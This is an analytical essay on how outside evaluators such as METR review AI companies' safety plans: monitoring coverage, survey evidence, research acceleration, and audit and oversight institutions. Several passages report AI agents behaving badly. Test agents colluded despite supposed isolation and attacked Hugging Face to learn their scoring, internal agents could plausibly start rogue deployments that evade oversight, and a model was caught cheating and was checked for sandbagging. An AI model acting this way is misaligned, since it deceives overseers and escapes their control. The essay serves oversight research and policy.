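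The most concrete comment on a mitigation was METR's recommendation that Anthropic raise its monitoring coverage of Claude Code, its AI coding tool, from 10% to nearly 100%. How much this gap matters depends on how often a model misbehaves. If monitoring covers a random tenth of sessions, even a perfect monitor has only a 10% chance of detecting a single bad act. If the model misbehaves in 20 separate sessions, the chance of detecting at least one is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. So 10% coverage might be enough to discover repeated misbehavior, but it would probably miss a single serious act.

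METR also suggested using several different AI models to check training tasks, so that one model's blind spot would not affect the whole check. It recommended testing the monitoring and code review by attacking them, which would have measured how effective they were.

### A survey of 16 staff

METR next reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February Risk Report. The danger is that AI becomes able to do scientific research, including research on AI itself, with so little human help that progress becomes too fast for anyone to keep it safe. Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 could not replace even its entry-level researchers, and concluded that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low.

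In May, METR agreed with the conclusion but found that the evidence didn't adequately establish it. The model did so well on most of Anthropic's tests that the results no longer set an upper limit on its abilities, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The survey's crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. If all 16 had put the chance at 40%, they would have ticked the same box as people who put it at 1%.

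The wording may also have biased people towards low answers. Staff could see from the survey's title and opening line that Anthropic would use it to decide whether the model had reached a higher danger level, and the key question appeared in a table about abilities "that we don't expect to see". Even so, five of the 16 first gave a higher answer. Three thought such a replacement was likely and two thought it was already possible. Anthropic then contacted those five to clarify their answers, and reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold.

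One of the five had never directly answered the question. In the original version of its review, METR (2026) objected that Anthropic had counted this missing answer as a "no". METR removed the objection from an updated version because it expected Anthropic to correct the text. The reviewers saw no sign that the company had put strong pressure on the other four, though they had only summaries of the conversations. They argued that a company that questions only the people who give worrying answers will tend to end up with fewer of them.

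The reviewers also objected that partial automation of research could be dangerous, whereas Anthropic had tried to show only that AI could not fully automate it. If AI did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people only chose the direction, progress could still speed up enormously.

METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the "very low" rating if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. It accepted the rating because of its own tests of Opus 4.6, and because the model had by then been in public use for months without credible reports that it was automating any dangerous field of research. Even when a rating is correct, poor evidence for it makes it harder for readers to decide how far to trust the next one.

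This review did not judge any mitigations because Anthropic's argument relied only on the model being too weak. METR also did not review the two sections on chemical and biological weapons, where filters matter much more. One of those sections contained the February rating that Anthropic later had to correct after finding that its filters had not been running on its contractor platforms. METR might well have missed this even if it had reviewed that section, since Anthropic did not know about it when it wrote the report.

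### The August report on misalignment

Mitigations play a larger part in the argument of Anthropic's second Risk Report. Two of the eight main claims in its misalignment section concern whether Anthropic's safeguards would prevent a catastrophe if a model were misaligned. An appendix describes the company's internal monitoring and its evaluations of the automated monitors. An outside reviewer could therefore examine Anthropic's stated case for its mitigations.

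In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their October review for METR as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have blocked or cut the review but made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

With this access, the reviewers could judge whether Anthropic's reasoning about its safeguards was sound, but they could not check its description of those safeguards against company records. Suppose a company writes that its monitor catches 90% of sabotage attempts. Reviewers who have only the document can ask whether 90% is enough and whether the company tested the monitor on realistic attempts, but they can't find out whether the true figure is 60%. Anthropic supplied much more data for METR's work on automated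 research that autumn.

### Had AI doubled the pace of research?

Anthropic's safety policy includes an early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the threshold requires that Anthropic observe or expect capabilities to be improving at twice the fastest pace it sustained before AI contributed much to the research. It must also be plausible that AI, and not just more computing power, is the cause. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in its assessment of Anthropic.

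In the public version of its August report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read a private version, which was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two, and that the company thought this estimate more likely to be too high than too low. But the company added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated from the private figures that one of the company's early indicators pointed to a speed-up of 1.97 times.

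The public sentence fairly stated Anthropic's best guess but left out the uncertainty, which mattered because the guess was so close to the threshold. Nobody can measure the pace of research precisely enough to tell 1.97 from 2. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". Readers of the public version would have thought the threshold was still some way off, when according to the private version Anthropic might already have crossed it.

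METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models as of 15 July was low. It also says the models had plausibly crossed the early-warning threshold by then. Both can be true because a company sets an early-warning threshold below the level of serious danger, to leave time to prepare.

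On the same day, METR published a broader study of how fast research at Anthropic was moving by October. It drew on benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal training data and interviews with staff. Brinsa reports several of the study's figures, which measure different things.

| What the figure measures | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Overall pace of improvement on well-specified tasks, in the judgement of most of METR's team | About 2 times the earlier pace; 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them |
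| Rise in Anthropic's scores on a combined set of benchmarks | 1.9 times the earlier pace, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8 |
| The same scores, under other assumptions about the difficulty of the tasks | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| How much faster staff felt they worked with the best internal model | About 12 times |

The staff's figure of 12 comes from informal polls, and METR treated it as very loose evidence. It conflicts with the other figures less than it seems to. Cotra reasons that capabilities grow through better methods and more computing power together. If growth in computing power hasn't sped up, methods must improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. Assuming for simplicity that these matter equally, research work has to increase by the square of that factor, or four to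 nine times. Good ideas also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra guesses that the increase needed at present is about tenfold. The model is crude, but it shows why a company can't infer the pace of its progress directly from a survey of how productive its staff feel.

METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation. It put AI's share of the increase by October at roughly 80%, a figure it called subjective and very uncertain. METR based these judgements only partly on the benchmark scores. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the reviewers found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for the safety policy, wrote that many of METR's conclusions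 matched his own, and accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check.

There is still some reason to trust the reviewers' judgement. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. People who find something unexpected are less likely to have read it into the evidence. But the reviewers could still have misread the evidence, and outsiders can't rule that out without the missing data.

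Cotra thinks Anthropic had crossed the threshold by the time METR published. Anthropic wrote in the first version of its stock market filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and in an amended filing on 10 November that it had done so. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on observations of current models.

Both November documents are mainly about capabilities and the pace of progress, not safeguards. But the threshold is part of Anthropic's safety plan, because crossing it is supposed to make the company take more care. This works only if the company recognises and admits that it has crossed the threshold. METR in effect tested this part of the plan by checking Anthropic's reading against the private figures, and found that the public could not tell how close Anthropic was to the threshold.

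### Four companies at once

*Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, is METR's widest assessment and covers the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. METR assessed whether these agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without any person's knowledge or permission.

Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the model's unedited reasoning, and private information about how staff used and monitored AI. METR organised the evidence into *means* (what harmful actions the agents could take), *motive* (whether they might attempt them) and *opportunity* (whether an attempt could succeed despite the safeguards). The assessment covers companies over a period, not a single model at its release, so METR can repeat it and tentatively planned to do so in late 2026.

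METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but that they lacked the means to make those deployments robust enough to survive serious attempts to find them and shut them down. METR expected this robustness to increase substantially in the coming months.

This comes closer to an outside verdict on mitigations than most of METR's reviews of Anthropic, because opportunity depends on how well the safeguards work. If agents plausibly had the opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, the companies' safeguards could not be relied on to prevent one. The reassuring half of the conclusion rests on the agents' limited means (what they were not yet able to do). METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes a separate exercise in which a METR researcher tested Anthropic's internal monitoring from inside the company. The researcher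 found that a skilled person could defeat the monitoring but that current models would find this very hard.

The report is much less useful for comparing companies, because METR tried not to invite comparisons of their capability or safety. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that it couldn't firmly defend and that mattered little to the main assessment. Any company could also have withdrawn without the public learning of it. Readers therefore get one assessment of four companies together and can't tell whose safeguards were weakest.

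### After a safeguard failed

METR also investigated the July attack on Hugging Face by agents OpenAI was testing. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) found that about 1,200 agents OpenAI believed were isolated from one another had been communicating, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed mainly to want to learn how the test was scored, which differs slightly from Hugging Face's conclusion that they were looking for the answers.

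A review after an incident can show that a mitigation failed, which METR's reviews of written arguments could not. OpenAI was relying on isolation, and it did not hold. Establishing that requires no statistical argument. But an investigation of one incident can't provide a failure rate, because it doesn't show how many other tests ran with the same kind of isolation and had no trouble.

METR's four-company report had assessed safeguards against agents that nobody had authorised. The attack differed somewhat, because OpenAI had started the agents itself and knew they were running, though it did not know what they were doing together. An outside review covers only the dangers its reviewers think to ask about, so a company could have passed METR's assessment and still been open to this kind of failure.

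### What a sample like this can show

METR's work on OpenAI before the attack was mostly of a different kind. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes a pre-release evaluation of GPT-5 that examined what the model could do and whether it was hiding anything, but did not test OpenAI's case that its safeguards were good enough. The evaluators used an AI to read GPT-5's reasoning, judged that GPT-5 was unlikely to be deliberately underperforming, and detected many cases of cheating. OpenAI also answered a checklist of assumptions, which made METR more confident that the test results were not misleading. METR later evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol before its release. The UK's AI Security Institute came closer to testing OpenAI's case for its safeguards when it tested those on GPT-5.5.

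METR says it lacks the relevant expertise in chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, so specialists such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio would have to check whether a company's filters block the information that matters. Companies rely on filters most in this area, so a review by METR leaves out some of the mitigations that most need an outside check.

METR agreed with Anthropic's ratings in four reviews, which is too small a sample to show that such ratings are usually right. If the four were independent draws from all the arguments a company might make, the calculation used for a filter with no failures would give an upper bound of about 53% on the share of arguments that METR would reject. The reviews are weaker evidence than that because they aren't independent. They involve one company and one reviewer and cover similar models, and two of them examine evidence from the same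 staff survey. Anthropic also agreed to be reviewed, which a company with a weaker case might not have done.

METR's reviews show that outsiders can find errors a company has missed, such as the wrong answer about training pressure and the miscounted survey response, and that a company will sometimes correct its report as a result. Although the sample is small, one good example is enough to show that each of these can happen, even if Anthropic is unusual.

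The sample can't be used to rank the companies. Most of the faults METR has published are in Anthropic's arguments, at least partly because METR has examined those most often.

METR's reasons for agreeing that the risk was low have not depended mainly on strong safeguards. In 2025 it cited the limited capabilities of Opus 4 and experience with earlier models. In both of its spring 2026 reviews, it gave weight to the time Opus 4.6 had already spent in public use without serious trouble. In the four-company report, the reason was that the agents lacked the means to make a rogue deployment robust. The argument from limited capabilities gets weaker with each new model. If capabilities at Anthropic are improving twice as fast as before, reviewers will soon have to decide whether the mitigations are good enough on their own, and they have so far done little testing that would help them decide.

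## How independent evaluation of safety plans could be organised

METR could check Anthropic's arguments only because Anthropic gave it access, and Anthropic decided what it would see. METR found errors this way, but it has not judged how likely any company's whole safety plan is to work. Whether evaluators make that judgement depends on who chooses them, what they can look at, and whether anyone asks them to make it.

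### Five questions about an evaluator

People call an evaluator independent for different reasons. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. This rules out the most obvious conflicts of interest. But an evaluator with no money at stake may still see only what the company chooses to show it, or need the company's permission to publish. Five questions cover more of the ground:

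1. Who appoints the evaluator, and can they dismiss it?
2. Who pays?
3. What may the evaluator see?
4. Who controls what it publishes?
5. Does its remit include the chance that the plan will succeed?

The fifth question is more about usefulness than independence, but good answers to the other four are worth little without a good answer to this one. GAO did not run the programmes behind the 17 American sector assessments and had no reason to flatter the agencies that did, but its checklist did not cover whether any mitigation worked.

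### METR's terms

METR does best on financial independence. Donations pay for most of its work, and a small part of its income comes from a contract with the European AI Office. It refuses donations made or directed by employees of frontier AI companies. It takes no payment for its risk assessments, but it accepts free tokens for using the companies' models. During its autumn work at Anthropic, it used them mostly to analyse data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). A company could withdraw this benefit, though it is much smaller than a fee.

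The other terms have varied from one piece of work to the next, even within a few weeks of 2026.

| | October review of Anthropic's misalignment argument | November study of how fast Anthropic's research is moving | Terms Anthropic announced on 15 October |
|---|---|---|---|
| What METR could see | The internal version of the risk report | Internal data, plus about fifteen interviews over eleven weeks | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessment teams see |
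| Control of publication | Anthropic could block or cut the review | Anthropic could redact anything non-public | Anthropic can't block publication and can redact only certain categories |
| Remit | Whether the argument holds up | How much AI is speeding up research | Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices |

Anthropic did not use its power to block the October review. In November it redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Readers know about the redactions because METR had negotiated the right to disclose them and to state whether its findings depended on them. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, though it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic had removed.

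The October terms are better, at least as written. Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* that six METR researchers now have company laptops, desks and internal tools, and that Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. Anthropic can demand redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

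It is unclear whether these terms would have protected the evidence Anthropic cut from the November study. The company said it removed confidential information that could help other developers move faster. Such information doesn't obviously fit any of the three categories above, but those categories are only examples, and much of what speeds up research might count as architecture if the company reads the word broadly. METR's next study of the same subject should settle the question.

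The appointment of evaluators is the weakest point. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 reports on particular models since 2023, 12 of which METR wrote in partnership with developers. The three it wrote without any company's involvement all concern models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba, which makes Qwen. An outsider can test a public model without anyone's consent, but can't inspect a company's internal monitoring or find out whether the filters run on a platform that only contractors use.

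METR also recommends its own remit, which is to find out whether training may be hiding evidence of worse misalignment, whether AI agents inside a company could do serious harm without being caught, and how much AI is speeding up research. Answering the second question would come closest to showing whether a mitigation works. None of the three covers misuse by outsiders, and even good answers to all of them would not be enough to judge the whole plan.

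### Evaluators that the company invites

Under the current arrangement, a company gives evaluators access and lets them publish their findings. Anthropic has engaged SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and is in early talks with others, including Hugging Face. It compares the arrangement to banking, where regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. Unlike a bank, however, Anthropic can dismiss the people examining it.

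Car safety is a closer precedent. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem*, a post about how to organise AI testing, points to Euro NCAP, which has published independent crash ratings for new cars since 1997. Testing is voluntary, but manufacturers take part because they value strong ratings. The post suggests that AI companies could give their private tests to outside organisations, which would run them on every company's models and publish the results while keeping the questions secret. Until such organisations exist, companies could agree on a common way of running public tests and sign a joint report.

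Common tests would let readers compare companies, which METR's work so far does not. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, also argues that repeatable tests and the evaluators' expertise matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). But much of an AI company's safety plan consists of staff procedures, internal monitoring and intentions for models it has not yet built, and no standard test covers those.

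The main objection to invited evaluators is that the company will capture them. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) argues that METR is not, because it isn't really independent, has too few staff, and has only authority that Anthropic can revoke. Much of the evidence comes from METR's own disclosures that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. SE Gyges compares this with accountancy, where an auditor who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally be considered to have a conflict of interest.

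In its report on four companies, METR acknowledges that it depends on strong working relationships with companies, and that this influenced the design of the exercise and decisions along the way. For example, it set a relatively high bar for challenging redactions. It still stands by its conclusions.

METR said publicly that Anthropic's evidence on automated research was inadequate and that the company had questioned only the staff who gave worrying answers. A captured reviewer would probably not have published either criticism. Capture is more likely to affect what a reviewer fails to do, such as contest a redaction or draw a comparison, and outsiders can't see those omissions.

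Anthropic announced its new terms a month after SE Gyges published the complaint, and they answer part of it. A company that can't veto a report has less power over the people writing it, but they know it can still end their access. Anthropic could reduce this pressure by granting access for a fixed term of, say, two years, and by letting METR announce any early withdrawal of access and the reason for it. Dismissing a critic would then do some damage to Anthropic's public reputation. A company that never invited evaluators would still avoid that damage, which is the main argument for requiring outside evaluation by law.

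### Audits required by law

Financial audits are the obvious precedent for a law requiring independent evaluation of safety plans. Large companies choose and pay their own auditors, but the law requires the audit and disqualifies auditors who are too close to the company. An AI law could apply the same rules to safety plans and also forbid a company to dismiss an evaluator during an investigation.

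Existing rules require much less than this. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to describe in their safety frameworks how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the effectiveness of mitigations. When they release a new model, they must also disclose how far outside evaluators were involved. The law does not require outside evaluation itself, so a company could presumably comply by reporting that it had used no outside evaluators. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, largely follows California's approach.

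The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is more demanding. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to use safeguards that are robust against attacks such as jailbreaks. They also agree to have qualified outside evaluators test their most advanced models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find a suitable evaluator. Signing is voluntary, but the code is based on binding duties in the EU's AI Act. Outside testing of a model still covers less than an evaluation of the company's whole safety plan would.

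Companies have also made voluntary promises. Anthropic says it has signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose signatories pledge to work with independent auditors or evaluators. In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on every frontier company to give embedded evaluators continuing access, and committed Anthropic to doing so alone if necessary. METR went further in its comment on the US government's AI action plan. It suggested that officials consider, if circumstances call for it, preparing to require outside oversight of developers' safety and security plans once their work passes a certain size.

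Safety plans are hard to audit because an auditor needs something definite to check. An accountant can compare a balance sheet with bank statements under settled rules. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague for anyone to verify or refute, and that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful AI might try to undermine human control. An auditor in this position will tend to check what is easy, such as whether staff filled in the forms. In its earlier policy, Anthropic promised an outside review of this kind, limited to procedure.

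Lawmakers could begin with what auditors can already check, such as where a filter runs, what proportion of internal activity a company monitors, and whether the company has written down how much risk it will accept. These checks don't require a science of alignment. The law could also require companies to make claims precise enough to be proven wrong, which would give later auditors more to check. A poorly drafted law could leave auditors with less to check by rewarding companies for claiming as little as possible.

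### A public audit body that reports to the legislature

An audit required by law would still cover only the companies. The government's own measures, such as the voluntary review of new models in the United States, also need evaluation, and ministers have little reason to commission a harsh one. A public audit body reports to the legislature, so the people whose programme it criticises can't easily suppress its report.

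GAO's audit of the sector assessments shows that an audit body can find faults that many agencies share. But such a body has little power to make agencies act, since DHS has put off carrying out GAO's recommendation until 2027.

Access to companies is a harder problem, because they hold most of the evidence about safeguards. On 27 November 2026 Liam Byrne, chair of the House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, wrote to Anthropic about the redactions in METR's study. White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, replied a week later that the full report and the redacted information were too commercially sensitive to give to the committee. White accepted that this makes METR's work hard for others to verify, and called it a trade-off that the company keeps under review.

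The refusal is understandable, since a committee of politicians may not be well suited to keeping commercial secrets. But it left the committee, which wanted to know how fast AI research is moving, to rely on a nonprofit's summary, and the company under study had decided what that summary could contain. An audit office with a legal right to inspect company records could read the evidence in private and tell the committee whether it supported METR's conclusions. GAO already protects sensitive material in this way.

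A public auditor might lack staff who can interpret such evidence well. It could hire specialists for each job, perhaps from the same organisations that companies invite, as long as the auditor, not the company, chose them. The British government wants independent checks to be part of an international agreement, the "Manchester Compact" on keeping humans in control of AI, which it plans to seek during its G20 presidency in 2027. It has not yet decided who would do the checks or whether they would cover governments as well as companies.

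### A net assessment office for AI

None of these evaluators would normally see secret intelligence about potential attackers, yet whether a safeguard is adequate depends on who is trying to defeat it. A filter that takes a red team 40 hours to get past might stop attackers who give up after a weekend, but not a foreign state willing to assign 50 people to the task for a year. The company knows about the filter and the intelligence agencies know something about the attackers, so neither can judge alone whether the filter is adequate.

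A net assessment office would assess threats and safeguards together. Intelligence analysts would supply estimates of who wants to misuse AI and what they can do. Companies and agencies would supply their test results, security records and plans. The office's own staff would then estimate how the safeguards are likely to fare against the threats. Intelligence analysts could continue to leave domestic policy out of their estimates, as Sherman Kent wanted, because the office's staff would account for it.

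The precedents are the Net Evaluation Subcommittee and the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment. Both depended on the people in charge of American forces for information and were easy to close once those people lost interest. Companies own much of what an AI office would need, so it would require legal power over them as well as the support of a president or prime minister.

Secrecy is a more basic weakness. If an office briefs only the head of government, it may improve decisions without giving the public a way to tell whether the plan is sound, and a leader who receives a gloomy assessment can ignore it. A legislature could address this by setting up the office by law, giving its director a fixed term, and requiring a short public summary with the secret sources removed. The public audit body could check each year whether the summary matches the full version. These requirements would slow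 the office somewhat and might make its analysts more cautious, but Kent's system of published footnotes suggests that officials can disagree openly even about secret subjects.

A country can use more than one of the four. Invited evaluators already have the best access, so it would make sense to keep them and bar companies by law from dismissing them. A public auditor is better placed to judge the government's share of the plan. A net assessment office is worth funding mainly where the evaluation depends on secrets about the attacker, as it does for state-backed theft of a model and probably for terrorism.

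### A brief for evaluating protection against biological misuse

The evaluator needs a brief that leads to a verdict. Suppose a company wants to release a model that could help people make a biological weapon, and relies on filters to stop them. The evaluator might ask these questions.

| Question | Evidence |
|---|---|
| How much added risk is acceptable? | A limit that the company or a regulator sets before seeing any results |
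| How much could the model help with no safeguards? | A trial comparing people who use it with people who have only the internet |
| By what routes can anyone reach the model? | Account, billing and network records, as well as the company's list of products |
| Do the filters run on every route? | Harmless test requests that the filters should block, sent through each route, and a check that the logs recorded them |
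| How hard is it to get past the filters? | The time a skilled red team needs to defeat all the layers together |
| How fast does the company notice and repair a break? | Records of past jailbreaks, and a drill that staff don't expect |
| Could someone steal the model? | A simulated break-in |
| Do the red team and the trial resemble real attackers? | Police and intelligence records, if the evaluator can get them |

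The question about routes matters because Anthropic's eleven-month gap came from a mistake about routes. An evaluator who tested only the routes the company had thought of would have missed the gap too. Account records would have shown that contractors were using the models, and a single test request could then have revealed that the filter was off.

The evaluator then has to combine the answers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the limit is a 0.1% chance each year that the model contributes to an epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The evidence leaves the evaluator with three ranges:

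- Without safeguards, the model would add between 0.2% and 1% to the yearly chance of such an epidemic.
- The filters run on between 90% and 99% of the attempts that matter (coverage).
- Where they run, they stop between 90% and 98% of those attempts (effectiveness).

In the best case, the residual risk is 0.2% × (1 − 0.99 × 0.98), or about 0.006%. In the worst case, it is 1% × (1 − 0.90 × 0.90), or 0.19%. The limit lies between the two, so the evaluator can't say whether the plan passes or fails.

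But the evaluator can estimate how likely the plan is to pass. If every value within each range is equally likely and the three quantities are independent, the risk stays below the limit in about 82% of combinations. The same calculation shows which discoveries would matter most.

| Situation | Chance that the plan keeps risk below the limit |
|---|---|
| As described | About 82% |
| A fifth of attackers find a route with no filter | About 26% |
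| The same, but the filter is perfect wherever it runs | About 38% |

A single overlooked route around the filter would weaken this plan more than any plausible improvement to the filter could strengthen it. The evaluator should therefore spend more time looking for such routes than a company's own testers probably would, since those testers are usually trying to improve the filter.

A figure of 82% looks more precise than the evidence behind it. The first range is largely expert judgement, and the filters may well be weakest against the most dangerous attackers, which would break the assumption that the quantities are independent. An honest evaluator would widen the range and might write something like this:

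> We think it 60–85% likely that this plan will keep the added risk below 0.1% a year for the next six months. We assume we have found every route to the model, that real attackers are no more skilled than our red team, and that nobody steals the model. If a fifth of attackers could use an unfiltered route, we would lower the estimate to roughly 25%. We would withdraw the estimate if the company released a more capable model. We did not examine other companies' models.

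Readers could disagree with every part of this. A biologist who thought the first range too low could redo the calculation with a higher one. A minister might reasonably refuse to accept a 15–40% chance that the plan misses its target. A critic might object to the target itself, since a 0.1% yearly chance of 100,000 deaths means an expected 100 deaths a year. Whoever is responsible for the risk should set the target. An evaluator who set it would be deciding how much danger the public should accept, and would then have a stake in defending that decision.

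### Secrets

Every evaluator with good access is another place from which secrets can leak. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents of its own that year. In March, attackers stole a key to public AI models and ran up a large bill. In May, others probed its systems and tried but failed to reach internal data through a connection METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes nobody accessed sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near misses and increased its spending on security.

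An evaluator that works with several companies is an especially attractive target for attackers, since one break-in could expose all of them. Having evaluators work on the company's laptops, as METR's team now does at Anthropic, reduces this risk because most of the data never has to leave the company. It also lets the company record what the evaluators read, so the two sides should agree in advance on who may see those records.

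Anthropic argues that publishing some of METR's evidence would help competitors build more powerful models sooner, and anyone who thinks AI is already developing too fast should take that argument seriously. But it applies most strongly to the evidence about how fast AI is developing, so the public will have the most trouble checking the findings that bear on whether to slow down.

A second evaluator could help without Anthropic publishing any more of the study. Anthropic already works with the UK's AI Security Institute on the safety and security of its models. It could show the institute the unredacted study and let it publish one sentence on whether it would have reached the same conclusions. Two groups that read the evidence separately and agreed would be more convincing than one. A second reading would be particularly useful here because, according to METR, much of the redacted evidence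 had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to put it together.

### False assurance

An outside verdict can do harm if people trust it more than they should. A company benefits if it can tell customers and lawmakers that independent experts agreed with its risk rating, even if the experts examined only part of the plan. The public could be misled this way without anyone intending it. SE Gyges calls the proposal to embed METR so suspicious that it looks like an attempt to evade oversight. There is little evidence of such a motive, and Anthropic has published plenty of embarrassing material that a company trying to evade oversight would have withheld.

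Cotra, who works at METR but writes in a personal capacity, thinks the best protection is for evaluators to publish their evidence as well as their verdicts. Outsiders would still have to trust that the evaluators weren't lying, but would no longer have to rely on the evaluators' judgement on difficult scientific questions. Other companies could learn from details they rarely get from one another, and scientists who have nothing to gain from faster AI development could join the debate about what is safe enough. People could also tell good evaluators from lenient ones, which would make it harder for a company to seek out a lenient one.

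Bot Mutiny reports that METR's November study gave a main benchmark estimate of 1.9 times the earlier pace, and a figure of 1.4 for the same calculation with every developer's models included. To explain the difference, METR suggested that either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models are. A reader who finds neither explanation convincing can give more weight to the lower figure. Someone who saw only the conclusion that the pace of progress had roughly doubled would not have known that the estimate was open to dispute.

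Cotra argues that evaluators should for now concentrate on producing evidence instead of verifying companies' claims, because the claims are too vague to verify. This is persuasive for misaligned AI, where nobody agrees on how to measure the danger, but less so for filters against biological weapons, where a company can make a precise claim that an outsider can test. Officials who decide whether to permit a release will also have to judge the company's safety plan even if evaluators don't, and they would probably judge it less well than people who had spent months with the evidence.

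Evaluators can't be fully open about their work. METR's report on the Hugging Face attack included an appendix on its methods but, as Cotra acknowledges, not the prompts or code it used. Evaluators can at least state what they did not examine. METR's verdicts on Anthropic did not cover chemical and biological weapons, and a reader who knew only that METR had agreed the risk was low could easily have assumed they did.

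### Staff and time

Few people can do this work, and companies compete to hire them, but it needs fewer of them than one might expect. METR's eleven-week study at Anthropic took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, or roughly 28 working weeks. A study of that size on each of METR's three questions, twice a year, at all nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's index would take about 1,500 working weeks a year, or a little over 30 people working full time. Covering biological misuse, cybersecurity and government policy would add to the total, and the first study at a new company would probably take longer.

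A government could afford several times that number of evaluators, but finding them is harder. They have to understand how frontier models are trained and must not own shares in the companies that train them, which excludes many of the best-qualified people. Repeatable tests would help, because specialists could design them and less experienced staff could run them. Checking where filters run requires ordinary security auditors more than AI experts.

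Time may be the tighter constraint. Anthropic's August report described its models as of 15 July, and METR published its review of the section on automated research sixteen weeks later, on 5 November. Anthropic has promised a new report every three to six months, so a review on this schedule can arrive when the next report is nearly due. If the company's models are improving twice as fast as they used to, readers can learn even less about November's models from a review of July's.

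If a law required a full evaluation before every release, companies would have to wait or evaluators would have to hurry. Companies would object that rivals in other countries faced no such delay. Officials might then shorten the evaluation to fit the release schedule, leaving the evaluator too little time to find anything serious. A month may be enough to test what a model can do, but it is hardly enough to also find every way an intruder could reach it and stage a test break-in.

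Continuing access avoids much of this problem. Most of a safety plan stays the same from one model to the next, including the monitoring, the server security and the list of routes. Evaluators who already work inside a company could examine these throughout the year and spend the weeks before a release on whatever the new model had changed. If they still needed more time than the company wanted to give them, the law could either make the company wait or allow the release on condition that the company published the evaluators' unfinished verdict and unanswered questions. For a model that might help someone start an epidemic, a few weeks' delay would usually do much less harm than a mistake.
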